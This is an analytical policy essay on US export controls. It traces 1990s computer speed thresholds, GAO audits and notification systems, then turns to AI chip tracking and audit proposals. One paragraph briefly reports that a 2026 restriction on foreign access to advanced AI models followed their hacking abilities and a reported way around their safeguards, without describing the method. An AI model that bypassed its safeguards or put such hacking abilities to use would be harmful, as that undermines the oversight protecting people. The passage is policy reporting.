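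The need to act quickly is a good reason not to demand a full cost-benefit study of every control, but a weaker reason to skip a few pages on how many shipments officials expect to stop and how buyers might get around the limit. BIS also ends up doing some of the skipped work later. After the 2022 rule, it had to explain that it did not mean to cover telecommunications equipment such as internet routers, and it simplified a performance calculation that companies had found too complex. An early estimate would not have caught every such problem, but BIS had about six months to look for them.

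The shortage of staff matters most when officials have only days to act. In June 2026, the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models because of their hacking abilities and a reported way around their safeguards. The order covered all non-US persons, even those in the United States, so the company effectively had to shut the models off worldwide, according to Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*. The government withdrew the restriction 18 days later. Officials may not have foreseen the worldwide shutdown, but they could have by asking Anthropic whether it could tell its foreign users from American ones.

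## The case for starting with reporting, audits or provisional rules

Officials who have only days to act can still choose how much to impose. A third view is that they should start with a procedure that costs little, produces data and is easy to tighten or drop. They might require exporters to give notice of sales, make buyers hire an auditor, or write a rule that expires on a fixed date. Casper and colleagues make this argument for registering AI models. For export controls, the best historical test is the notification system that the United States set up for fast computers in 1998.

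### Ten days to object

In 1996, the US government stopped requiring licences for most computer exports and sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 contained 50 countries of military or proliferation concern, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. An exporter needed a licence to sell a military user in one of these countries a computer above 2,000 MTOPS, but could sell a civilian user anything up to 7,000 MTOPS without one. The exporter had to work out whether a buyer was military or civilian. In a September 1998 report, GAO noted that this could be hard in China without information that only the government had. By then, exporters had illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary had pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law.

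Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian user in a tier 3 country. Commerce passed each notice to the Defense, State and Energy departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any agency objected in writing within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Otherwise it could ship the computer.

When GAO audited the system in 1999, exporters had filed 938 notices in just over 13 months. Agencies had objected to 101 of them, or over 10 percent, and these went to formal licence review. Commerce approved 16 of the applications with extra conditions, denied six and returned 79 without action, typically because the exporter withdrew or did not supply missing information in time. Exporters still could not make the sale if their application was returned, because the agencies had already decided that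 the sale needed a licence.

These notices could stop a sale, because exporters had to file them in advance and wait. Critics' objection that reporting doesn't stop sales does apply to reports filed after shipment, such as the monthly ones that BIS now accepts in place of some licences under the remote access rule.

The agencies also had information that exporters lacked. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications users because it believed they had close ties to the military. Nine objections concerned buyers that had earlier received American computers without a licence. Commerce replied that the nine cases were less than 3 percent of such earlier exports. But many of the other buyers may never have ordered again, so that percentage does not measure how many unsuitable buyers the system missed.

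Supporters thought the system's benefits justified its small burden on companies and the government. The House Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000) records an October 1999 hearing at which Gary Milhollin testified. Milhollin ran a research group on nuclear proliferation and had urged Congress to adopt the system. He said it had blocked a $250,000 sale to the operator of India's plutonium-producing reactors and a $348,000 sale to a Chinese institute that made rocket casings. Companies had to fill out a form and wait ten days, and the government handled three or four notices a day.

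Dan Hoydysh, who spoke for the computer makers, described burdens that Milhollin's account left out. Many companies sold through distributors who sold to other distributors, so they could not name the final user when they shipped. Some lost sales, and others removed features to get their products below the threshold. Desktop computers were also starting to pass 2,000 MTOPS, and a market research firm forecast that about five million machines of this kind would be sold worldwide in 2000. A notification system is manageable only while the threshold keeps the number of notices small. The government raised the threshold to 28,000 MTOPS by February 2001, but the law required a six-month wait before each increase, which Hoydysh said was longer than many products stayed on the market.

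The system also produced worse data than it could have. Commerce could have recorded what happened after each application by adding one column to its database. Instead, it did not track whether exporters resubmitted the 79 returned applications, and relied on its licensing officers' memories. Some exporters withdrew an application and sold a computer just under 2,000 MTOPS instead, so a blocked sale did not always leave the buyer without a computer.

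A new notification requirement might help control AI chip exports. Researchers proposed one in June 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). It would be weak against front companies with clean records, because agencies can object only to buyers they have reason to suspect.

### Getting inspectors in

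The 1998 system required Commerce to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after its delivery to a tier 3 country. GAO found that Commerce had checked only 104 of the 390 exported in the first year, including 21 of 33 in Russia and one of 191 in China. China allowed no visits until June 1998, which ruled out 105 checks. Another 82 computers went there after that date without the Chinese end-user certificate that the new arrangement called for. Commerce did not require exporters to get the certificate until February 1999. It also complained that the compulsory visits took its officers away from investigations.

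One visit did lead officials to two computers that a distributor had apparently sold to a military user. But even friendly governments can refuse access. Britain, Germany and France did not let American officials inspect computers on their territory, although they ran the checks themselves and passed on the results. If a government refuses every kind of inspection, the United States can refuse future sales, but the 105 computers were already in China.

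Private auditors might be more welcome than American officials, and there could be more of them. Grunewald writes in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. He proposes that BIS accredit private firms and require importers of certain goods to hire one. The auditor would visit data centers at random, compare the number of servers with the records, inspect a few closely and report suspected diversion to BIS. BIS could make the audit a condition of a licence or waive the licence requirement for buyers who accept an audit.

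Grunewald estimates that BIS would need 6 to 14 staff to run the program and that audits would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price. At that level of spending, auditors would have a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of any given chip within six months. They would make about 70 visits a month, so the estimate holds only if nearly all the chips are at a few hundred sites.

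Six months is also long enough for smugglers to have the chips running in China, so an audit is more useful for cutting off a dishonest buyer's next order than for recovering the last one. An audit cannot easily detect a Chinese company that rents the chips remotely, because every server would be where it should be. The importer would also pay its own auditor, giving the auditor a reason to be lenient. BIS could penalize an auditor who did not follow the approved plan, but an auditor could follow the plan without looking very hard.

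Auditors could save money by directing a video tour remotely, but Avellar (2026) warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a smuggler could stage the tour or generate the video with AI.

### Chips that help to locate themselves

Chips can do part of the inspector's job. In delay-based location verification, a trusted server in a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

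*maximum distance in kilometers = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers, so it cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. To fake a location, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret signing key and have a computer near the server reply in its place.

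*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that a company like Nvidia would spend under $1 million on the chip's software update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year on 100 to 500 servers. Audits, legal work and investigations would add to this, and losing foreign customers' trust could cost much more. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors.

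Governments could reward chipmakers for adding location checks instead of requiring them. The AI Diffusion Rule allowed companies in partly restricted countries to buy the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, then worth about $42.5 million. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, pointed out that a smuggler could set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars and use this allowance. He proposed cutting it to 200 chips in less trusted countries, while keeping it at 1,700 for chip models that BIS certified as secure. The manufacturer would have to prove that the security features worked, and BIS could revoke the certificate if someone found a way around them. BIS has since rescinded the rule, but it could offer the same deal under another licensing policy.

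Location checks do not show who is using a chip, and they cannot follow one that is in transit or in a warehouse. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. Burga replies that a chip going silent is itself a warning sign. But CSIS notes that many data centers have little or no outside internet access and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so legitimate chips can go silent too. If 5 percent of a million legitimate chips were silent in a given month, officials would have to separate the smuggled chips from 50,000 false alarms. Nobody can say whether the real figure is 5 percent or 0.1 percent without trying the system on ordinary customers.

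Such a trial may be starting. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in a congressional bill, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia said in late November that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its location tool, which already covers more than 100,000 chips. The tool will show how often honest customers' chips stop reporting their location, but much less about how well smugglers can fool it.

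Congress may not wait for the results. Its leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism of its choice, which could be periodic audits. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections have to be random, because a buyer who knows the date can move the evidence. Avellar suggests delay checks for every chip, with a video or in-person inspection when something looks wrong.

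### Alternatives that nobody assessed

Someone still has to compare these procedures, and the government did not do so in the 1990s. Buyers could add processors to a computer after delivery or link several computers together, and in 1998 GAO found no government review of alternatives that would address this. The two options it listed were to rate each computer at the highest speed to which a buyer could upgrade it, or to require manufacturers to modify exported computers so that nobody could upgrade them past the limit.

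By December 2000, GAO had collected 12 ideas from government laboratories, agencies and computer companies. These are six of them, with the main objection to each.

| Idea | How it would work | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count processors | Require a licence for computers with, say, eight or more | Experts disagree about what counts as one processor |
| Rate computers at their highest upgradeable speed | Treat a computer with one chip and three empty slots as having four chips | Buyers can still link separate computers |
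| Use sales figures | Exempt a model after several hundred domestic sales | Sales do not measure the security risk |
| Tag and monitor | Attach a device that reports to the United States | Users can tamper with it, and it cannot show what the computer is for |
| Control networking equipment | Restrict the parts that link computers | Factories around the world make them |
| Match the threshold to linked computers | Raise it to 50,000–70,000 MTOPS | Critics doubt that officials could set the level consistently |

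Neither the government nor anyone else had fully assessed whether any of the 12 would work. GAO recommended that a panel of experts do so. The Commerce and Defense departments answered that officials were already studying the issue, but provided no documents showing this when GAO asked for them. Critics of location verification now repeat some of the objections to tagging.

Two months later, in February 2001, the Pentagon reported that buyers had been able to get around MTOPS controls easily since late 1999, according to Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software*. It recommended abandoning the controls and protecting the specialized programs that the military runs on fast computers. Unlike the computers, these programs could not be assembled from ordinary parts. But most officials and industry representatives whom GAO interviewed thought that the programs worth protecting were already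 classified, under export control or closely guarded by their owners, and that nobody could control ordinary commercial software. The Pentagon's proposal might therefore have added little protection, though it would have saved the cost of controlling hardware that buyers could easily replace.

### Rules that expire and rules that stay

An expiry clause ends a rule on a set date unless officials renew it. A review clause only requires them to reexamine the rule, which stays in force even if they never do. Both clauses take some staff time, and because neither detects anything itself, they depend on data from notices, audits or customs records.

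The history of MTOPS suggests that compute-based controls need review every year or two. A 1995 Stanford University study advised the government to review the controls every year. In December 1997, experts from government, industry and universities judged MTOPS still adequate for single computers, but advised re-evaluating any such measure every two years. By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was no longer valid.

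The strongest objection to provisional rules is that they tend to stay in place. Five years after the Pentagon recommended dropping MTOPS controls, McLoughlin and Fergusson still listed repeal of the 1998 computer provisions as an option for Congress. BIS left the AI Diffusion Rule in its regulations for 22 months without enforcing it.

A rule whose status is unclear can still affect companies. When the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, chip factories were unsure whether a related rule on checking their customers still applied. They generally kept complying, according to a congressman's letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. The letter asked BIS to clarify whether the requirement still applied.

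An automatic expiry date would answer part of the objection, because officials would have to act to keep a rule rather than to end it. This can fail if officials can extend the rule by other means. The Export Administration Act, the main export control law of the time, lapsed in 2001, but presidents kept its regulations in force under emergency powers until Congress replaced it in 2018. With an expiry date, the targeted buyer would also know how long to wait. Officials could reduce that problem by setting conditions for renewal in advance, such as a minimum number of sales blocked because of notices in the past two years. A buyer could then expect a working control to continue, and companies would know what evidence might end it.

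## How the 1995 Stanford study derived a threshold for computer exports

Officials who review a threshold every year or two need a method for setting it. In *Building on the Basics*, a study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense departments, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) tried to derive a threshold for computer exports from evidence about machines and military needs, using steps that others could repeat.

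Before the study, governments had set the threshold mostly by bargaining. In 1991 the United States and Japan, the main suppliers, agreed to require safeguards on computers above 195 MTOPS. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed raising the level to 2,000, and after talks with Japan it settled for 1,500. Goodman and colleagues complained that the government tended to put off reviews until industry became very insistent. They had about three months to do their own review because officials wanted the results before the next talks with Japan.

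### Three premises that must all hold

The method starts from three basic premises behind computer export controls:

- Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and a country without such computers can solve these problems only badly or not at all.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on these problems.
- The computers have features that allow governments to control them effectively.

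An export control has no purpose unless there is a military need for the computers and a country able to act on that need. For example, a computer that can design an advanced fighter is of little use to a country that cannot manufacture one. Even a control with a good purpose will fail if governments cannot control the computers.

Goodman and colleagues tested the premises by looking for a range of thresholds high enough to enforce and low enough to keep important military work out of reach. If such a range exists, officials can pick a threshold from it; otherwise, at least one premise does not hold.

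### The lower bound

A threshold is too low if the targeted countries can get faster computers anyway. The lower bound is therefore the speed of the fastest computer those countries already have or the fastest Western computer that sellers and officials cannot track, whichever is faster.

Russia, China and India all built their own machines. India had begun partly because its weather bureau installed a Cray supercomputer in 1986 under export conditions that barred other Indian scientists from using it. By 1992 India had a computer with a peak speed of roughly 1,500 MTOPS. But engineers in all three countries were increasingly using Western processors, and they usually got these processors working in large machines months or years after Western firms did. By 1995 the fastest computers that buyers could easily get were American.

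To decide which American computers were uncontrollable, Goodman and colleagues considered a machine's size, age, entry price and numbers sold, whether the maker used dealers, and how easily an owner could add processors. The Silicon Graphics Challenge series was hard to control by most of these measures. Customers had installed several thousand, many of them bought through third parties. A PowerChallenge cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. Owners of most machines of this kind could add processors by switching the computer off and inserting new boards. Silicon Graphics was confident that it knew where nearly all its machines were, but it could not know how fast each one was after any upgrades.

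None of these factors had an exact cut-off. Companies' estimates of how many installed machines would make tracking difficult ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Goodman and colleagues also judged that a computer becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, because owners have started to resell it by then.

The 1995 Stanford study put the lower bound for a threshold at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. It expected the bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The nearer forecast is safer than it looks because computers were expected to become uncontrollable about two years after they came onto the market, so the machines that would be uncontrollable in 1997 were already appearing in 1995. The forecast for the end of the decade depended on computers that nobody was selling yet.

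The 1995 Stanford study mostly left clusters of linked workstations out of the calculation. Ordinary networks were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a single large machine, so a cluster could do well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as testing possible keys to a code, but badly on weather forecasting. Counting clusters at their full combined speed would have raised the lower bound.

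### The upper bound

A threshold is too high if it frees computers from export controls that important military work depends on. Whether it does depends on the least computing power that work requires, which may be far below what engineers actually use. The designers of the F-117A stealth aircraft used an IBM mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS, but senior scientists at Lockheed, its maker, estimated that a 0.8 MTOPS computer would have been just enough.

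Goodman and colleagues asked engineers to name the smallest computer that could run their programs, then looked up its rating. These engineers were used to asking for faster computers, and some of their answers were rather subjective. The team reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications but had time to interview people about only a small fraction of them. For the rest, it relied mainly on a Pentagon database that recorded the computers people used or expected to need.

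Most military uses fell below the lower bound, including the two that had traditionally justified the controls. A country could design a first-generation nuclear weapon with less than 1,500 MTOPS, but a more advanced design also required data from nuclear tests. Code-breakers could divide their work among many small machines. Above the lower bound, the team found a group of research and development uses starting at roughly 7,000 MTOPS. A second group, starting at about 10,000, was military operations such as detailed weather forecasting, battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles.

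The upper bound is the start of the nearest group above the lower bound, so it jumps whenever the lower bound overtakes a group.

| Date | Lower bound (MTOPS) | Nearest group of military uses above it | Valid thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 | About 7,000 | About 5,000 to 7,000 |
| Late 1996 or 1997 | About 7,500 | About 10,000 | About 7,500 to 10,000 |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | Neither group starts this high | Depends on whatever uses need still more |

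If the lower bound grew steadily between the last two forecasts, it would pass 10,000 during 1998. After that, the case for any threshold would depend on the most demanding programs, such as simulations that maintain confidence in old nuclear weapons without testing them. Goodman and colleagues noted that other countries might instead use simpler safety measures that need much less computing.

### Choosing a number inside the range

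The method leaves the choice of threshold to officials, and Goodman and colleagues described how different goals lead to different choices. Officials who want to control whatever they can would set the threshold at the lower bound, which was about 5,000 in 1995. Officials who care only about denying particular military uses would set it just below the first group of uses, at about 7,000. Between those levels, a faster computer lets the buyer do little that it could not already do, so controlling it loses sales for almost no gain in security.

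Officials can also weigh lost sales directly against lost security. They would count the military uses that first become possible at each computer speed and the computers sold at each speed, then look for a threshold above most of the sales and below most of the uses.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the lower bound is 5,000 MTOPS. American companies could sell 2,000 computers a year rated between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, and 100 a year rated between 7,000 and 10,000. Two military uses need at least a computer in the slower range, and 20 need at least one in the faster range. A threshold of 7,000 would allow 2,000 sales a year but give up control over two military uses. Raising it to 10,000 would allow only 100 more sales a year and give up control over 20 more uses, so 7,000 is the better choice.

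This calculation treats every use as equally dangerous, although one of the two in the slower band might matter more than the other 21 together. Past sales can also understate future demand, which can grow quickly once the price of a fast computer falls. Goodman and colleagues illustrated the idea with hypothetical curves but did not carry it out, because weighing economic interests against security was outside their purpose.

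### The thresholds of January 1996

The government announced its decision in October 1995 and put it into force the following January. The new rules had a different threshold for each tier of countries.

| Buyers | Licence needed | Compared with the study's 1995 range |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (Western Europe, Japan and others) | Never | No threshold |
| Tier 2 (South Korea, Latin America and others) | Above 10,000 MTOPS | Start of the second group of military uses |
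| Tier 3 (China, Russia, India and others), civilian | Above 7,000 MTOPS | Top of the range |
| Tier 3, military or weapons-related | Above 2,000 MTOPS | Less than half the lower bound |
| Tier 4 (Iran, Iraq, North Korea and others) | For nearly any computer | Practically an embargo |

The 7,000 and 10,000 levels match the study's two groups of military uses. The study forecast that the 7,000 level would become unenforceable in late 1996 or 1997, so officials had at most two years before they needed a new number.

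The 2,000 level does not follow from the study. GAO found that officials could neither explain it nor produce documents showing how they had reached it. They said that the agencies had agreed on the figure together "to be more conservative" and that there were no minutes of the meetings. A limit this low might still have some use, because it forbids a company from selling directly to a known weapons laboratory, even if the laboratory can buy the same machine from a dealer.

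The number of approved licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in fiscal year 1997, while reported exports of fast computers rose to 3,330. GAO cautioned that the rule change might not fully explain these shifts. About 85 percent of the computers exported between January 1996 and September 1997 performed at between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, mostly within the range that Goodman and colleagues considered uncontrollable.

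### When no threshold is valid

The method can also show that no threshold will work. This would happen if uncontrollable computers became powerful enough for every important military use, if the countries able to pursue those uses stopped being a threat, or if the fastest computers on the market were barely faster than the ones anybody could buy. Goodman and colleagues thought the last of these could happen if manufacturers moved from building special supercomputers to selling ordinary parts that buyers could combine.

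A threshold can also fail because it uses the wrong measure. Battlefield communications depend on how well computers exchange data, which MTOPS hardly captures. Near the lower bound, many models had similar ratings, and good software could make up for a difference of tens of percentage points. A threshold there would restrict some computers but not others that could do the same work.

In April 1998, Goodman and Wolcott returned to the question with a new co-author, Patrick Homer. The Commerce Department described their study as part of President Clinton's 1993 decision to reassess computer controls periodically. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded that the controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". Fast computers had plenty of military uses, but it was getting harder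 to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue, and that would suffer badly without computers that governments could still control.

The Stanford study also discussed a proposal to rate computers by the highest speed to which they could be upgraded, which would have dealt with the Silicon Graphics problem. GAO took this as evidence that a different procedure could make some "uncontrollable" computers controllable again. The lower bound therefore depends on both the machine and the licensing rule, and a study that considers only the existing rule may set it too high.

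### What the auditors found missing

GAO examined whether the government had enough evidence for its decision, without trying to work out the right threshold. In September 1998, it reported that the Stanford study, the main support for the new rules, had two large gaps.

GAO's first criticism concerned the lower bound. Goodman and colleagues had asserted that the cost of controlling computers below it was no longer tolerable, but GAO found that they had never calculated that cost. GAO also objected to their vague cut-offs, such as the number of machines considered too many to track.

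Senators questioned the auditors on the day GAO released its report. According to the transcript in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), Senator Thad Cochran asked whether computers could count as uncontrollable merely because nobody was willing to pay to control them. Harold Johnson of GAO agreed that the study's definition allowed this. His colleague Jeffrey Phillips said the study's researchers had admitted that they had not met the terms of their own definition.

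Part of the cost would have been easy to estimate. At the same hearing, William Reinsch, the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for Export Administration, said that sending an official abroad for six weeks to check 20 computers might cost $30,000 or $40,000 in travel, or at most $2,000 per computer. At $2,000 each, visiting all 171 computers above 2,000 MTOPS that American companies exported to tier 3 countries in fiscal year 1997 would have cost about $340,000. Visiting all 3,330 exported worldwide would have cost about $6.7 million.

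These figures leave out salaries, repeat visits, the work of tracing resold machines, and lost sales, so the full cost could be many times higher. With those items added, an estimate like this would have let officials debate whether the cost was tolerable instead of relying on the study's judgment.

The government had also asked Goodman and colleagues to assess how countries of concern could use fast computers for military purposes, but they covered only American uses. Goodman told the auditors that the government did not systematically collect the necessary data, and the study recommended that it start. The Defense Department did not make the assessment either, because, according to a former official, nobody had assigned it the task. Officials instead placed countries in tiers using six criteria, including their weapons programs, their own export controls and their relations with the United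 States.

The study did little to test its premise about what other countries could do, and it based the upper bound on American needs instead of foreign ones. But a poorer country might accept cruder results from a slower machine, in which case a threshold of 7,000 would be too high to stop it. Or it might lack the test data, materials and engineers needed to make use of the computer, and then the control would prevent nothing.

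### What fast computers would do for nuclear programs

The Energy Department, whose laboratories design American nuclear weapons, supplied part of the missing assessment in June 1998. Its study found that the benefit of a fast computer depended on the complexity of the weapon and, above all, on good test data. According to GAO's summary, China's program stood to gain the most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. India and Pakistan, which had tested weapons in May 1998, might now make better use of computers between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Russia had so much test experience that it would gain less, mainly confidence that its existing weapons still worked. A country just starting out could manage with personal computers.

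Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had this kind of information before the 1996 rules, but the officials who wrote the rules did not use it. The Commerce Department said the information never reached them.

These results partly support the 1995 study, which also found that test data mattered more than computing power. But they undermine the assumption that only uses above the lower bound matter, because the range of computing power that might help India and Pakistan was entirely below the level that Goodman and colleagues thought anybody could control. Senator Fred Thompson found it amazing that American companies had been selling such computers to both China and India without individual licences. If the 1995 study was right about the lower bound, however, requiring licences would have delayed these sales more than it prevented them. The Energy Department's study did not examine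 whether controls would work, so it could not settle that question.

### Where else a buyer could go

GAO noted the missing cost figures and also doubted the claim that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were available worldwide. It asked manufacturers and governments in Europe and Asia who else sold them. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market. Three Japanese companies competed with them globally, but two reported no sales to tier 3 countries and the third did not break down its sales by country. A German company had made several sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries. A British company said it could build such machines but had never sold one outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain had export controls similar to those of the United States.

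The targeted countries' own computers were still weak. American officials believed that China's machines ran at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, and could not confirm China's announcement of one at 13,000. An Energy Department official said that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS. American exporters told GAO that they had not lost any sales in tier 3 countries to foreign competitors, but by then they could sell civilian customers anything up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, so this is weak evidence of what a stricter rule would have done.

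GAO had a strong case on the statutory test of foreign availability, which counts only non-US sources. However, Goodman and colleagues made a different claim, that American computers were so widespread that a buyer could get one somewhere. GAO's own research lends this some support. German and British officials said they did not enforce American restrictions on re-exporting computers that had left the United States without a licence. A computer shipped to Germany could therefore be resold to a buyer in China, with only the seller responsible for following American law. GAO could not establish whether this had happened.

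### How the authors and the government replied

The auditors told the Senate hearing that Goodman and colleagues considered their information sufficient for their theoretical approach but were less sure how precisely they had defined "uncontrollable". Reinsch added that companies had given the researchers sales data in confidence, so they could not publish it. That may be true, but outsiders were meant to be able to repeat the method, and they cannot do so without the data.

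Reinsch mainly answered that the market had proved the study right. By 1998, he said, manufacturers had sold thousands of computers between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS and a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000. His staff had found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering used machines, many above 2,000 MTOPS. He thought GAO had given "the right answer to the wrong question", because a weapons program might need only four or five computers, or perhaps ten, and could get them even if no foreign industry could compete with IBM.

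His last point is good, and it counts against the statutory test wherever a few items are enough for the weapon. The sales figures are weaker evidence, because they show that fast computers spread about as quickly as the study forecast, but not what it would have cost to track them. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies exported only 329 computers above 7,000 MTOPS. Companies had expected tracking to become difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand computers, so 329 is near the low end of that range.

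Reinsch also argued that computers were not a bottleneck in weapons production, because American engineers had built the weapons then in service with computers below 1,000 MTOPS. The Defense Department's list of critical technologies described fast computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare, but Reinsch replied that a technology can help without being indispensable. The Defense Department argued that it had considered the security risks and that the Stanford study was only one of many sources. GAO examined the four sources that officials named and found that officials consistently cited only the Stanford study. The House Select Committee (1999) also called the study a key element in the relaxation of export controls.

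Johnson and Reinsch disagreed about the order of the analysis as well as the evidence. Johnson wanted officials to assess the danger first, because there would be no reason to control fast computers if a country could do no harm with them. Reinsch said the administration had first asked what it could control and then looked at security. He saw little point in studying the dangers of computers whose spread nobody could stop.

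Reinsch's order, with the lower bound set before the security assessment, saves work when a product is as common as a personal computer. It is much less convincing for a machine that has sold a few hundred units, because the study defined controllability by what governments and sellers would pay, and they will pay more to stop a greater danger. The same computer could be worth tracking if it might improve a warhead but not if it might only improve a weather forecast. The lower bound therefore cannot be set entirely before the security assessment.

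GAO said that a realistic assessment would need actual data, an estimate of enforcement costs, and a comparison of alternative procedures that might extend the controls. The government had done none of this before its 1995 decision. It later drew on the 1998 study to justify raising the thresholds in July 1999. In 2000, GAO reported that neither law nor regulation yet defined "uncontrollable".

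## What happened when US law required a justification for each new threshold

Congress had already ordered the government to produce better evidence for the next thresholds by the time GAO criticized the evidence behind the 1996 ones. According to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997), Congress acted on reports that Russia and China had evaded US controls and acquired American supercomputers for military research, including at nuclear weapons laboratories. President Clinton signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998 on 18 November 1997, after two veto threats.

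The Act introduced the ten-day notices and compulsory visits for fast computers. Section 1211 also required the President to report to Congress before changing the threshold for tier 3 countries such as China, Russia and India. The report had to do at least three things:

- address how far computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries
- address all potential uses of military significance for computers at the new level
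- assess how those uses would affect US national security.

Congress required a report only when the President changed the threshold, and the report did not have to cover the cost of enforcing the control or whether another procedure would work better. If the President left the threshold alone while computers got faster, the control would cover more and more ordinary machines without anyone having to justify it.

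Congress did not have to approve a new threshold, but it had time to pass a law blocking one before the level for notices rose. This period was six months at first, and an amendment in October 2000 cut it to 60 days. Presidents could raise the level for licences immediately, and usually did.

### Where the numbers came from

The Clinton and Bush administrations sent Congress five of these reports between July 1999 and December 2001.

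| Report | New licence threshold for tier 3 (MTOPS) | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military | Computers with eight and four Intel processors, expected by July 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers, 12,500 for military | Industry forecasts of processors due within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | An eight-processor computer rated at 26,000, expected in early 2001 |
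| January 2001 | 85,000 | A Pentagon projection of what tier 3 countries could build by linking computers by the end of 2001 |
| December 2001 | 190,000 | An industry forecast of 32-processor computers in early 2002 |

Most of these numbers came from manufacturers' product plans. In July 1999, for example, officials expected computers with new Intel processors to reach about 6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS, and they set the thresholds just above those figures. They argued that because computers at every speed had military uses, the threshold had to depend on what was widely available. They conceded that they would otherwise have wanted to control computers in the newly freed range, because buyers could use them for aircraft design, anti-submarine sensors and radar.

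GAO accepted that the July 1999 report had addressed the first two requirements. On the third, officials had explained why a strong computer industry matters to national security, but not how other countries' military uses of the computers would affect national security. They did not mention the Energy Department's year-old study of foreign nuclear programs. GAO also could not check whether the new levels were justified, because officials had taken their idea of "widely available" from the two Stanford studies, whose cut-offs were vague.

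The August 2000 report was weaker. Officials mentioned 22 military uses, but the 1998 Stanford study had listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new threshold. Of those, 47 ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that civilian buyers could now get without a licence. The Pentagon agency that wrote this part told GAO that it lacked the resources for its own review, so it used three of the study's ten categories. Officials also relied on the study when they wrote that most tier 2 and tier 3 countries were unlikely to make good military use of fast computers, but Goodman and his co-authors had said that they could not find out which countries could.

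In December 2000, Congress required GAO to audit every later report, with very little time to do it. *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 2001) records GAO's testimony on the 85,000 threshold. Susan Westin of GAO said that the President had not met the second and third requirements, but that GAO took no position on whether 85,000 was the right number. Senator Fred Thompson, who had pushed for the audits, said the country was "still flying blind" and that Congress would have to act by the next day if it wanted to stop the change.

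Thompson also complained that the threshold had risen more than fortyfold in a year, from 2,000 to 85,000 MTOPS. The 2,000 figure was the old threshold for military buyers. The threshold for civilian buyers rose from 12,300, about sevenfold, which was still much faster than processors were improving.

### Ten companies and one computer

The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American computer companies, wrote to the Commerce Department in August 2001 asking for a higher threshold. Industry representatives told Defense Department officials that 32-processor computers built on Intel's new Itanium chip would flood the market in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would capture it if the threshold stayed at 85,000 MTOPS. Such a computer would run at close to 190,000 MTOPS. The December 2001 report repeated the forecast and named ten companies in France, Germany, Japan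 and the United States as producers. President Bush announced the new threshold in January 2002, and it took effect on 5 March.

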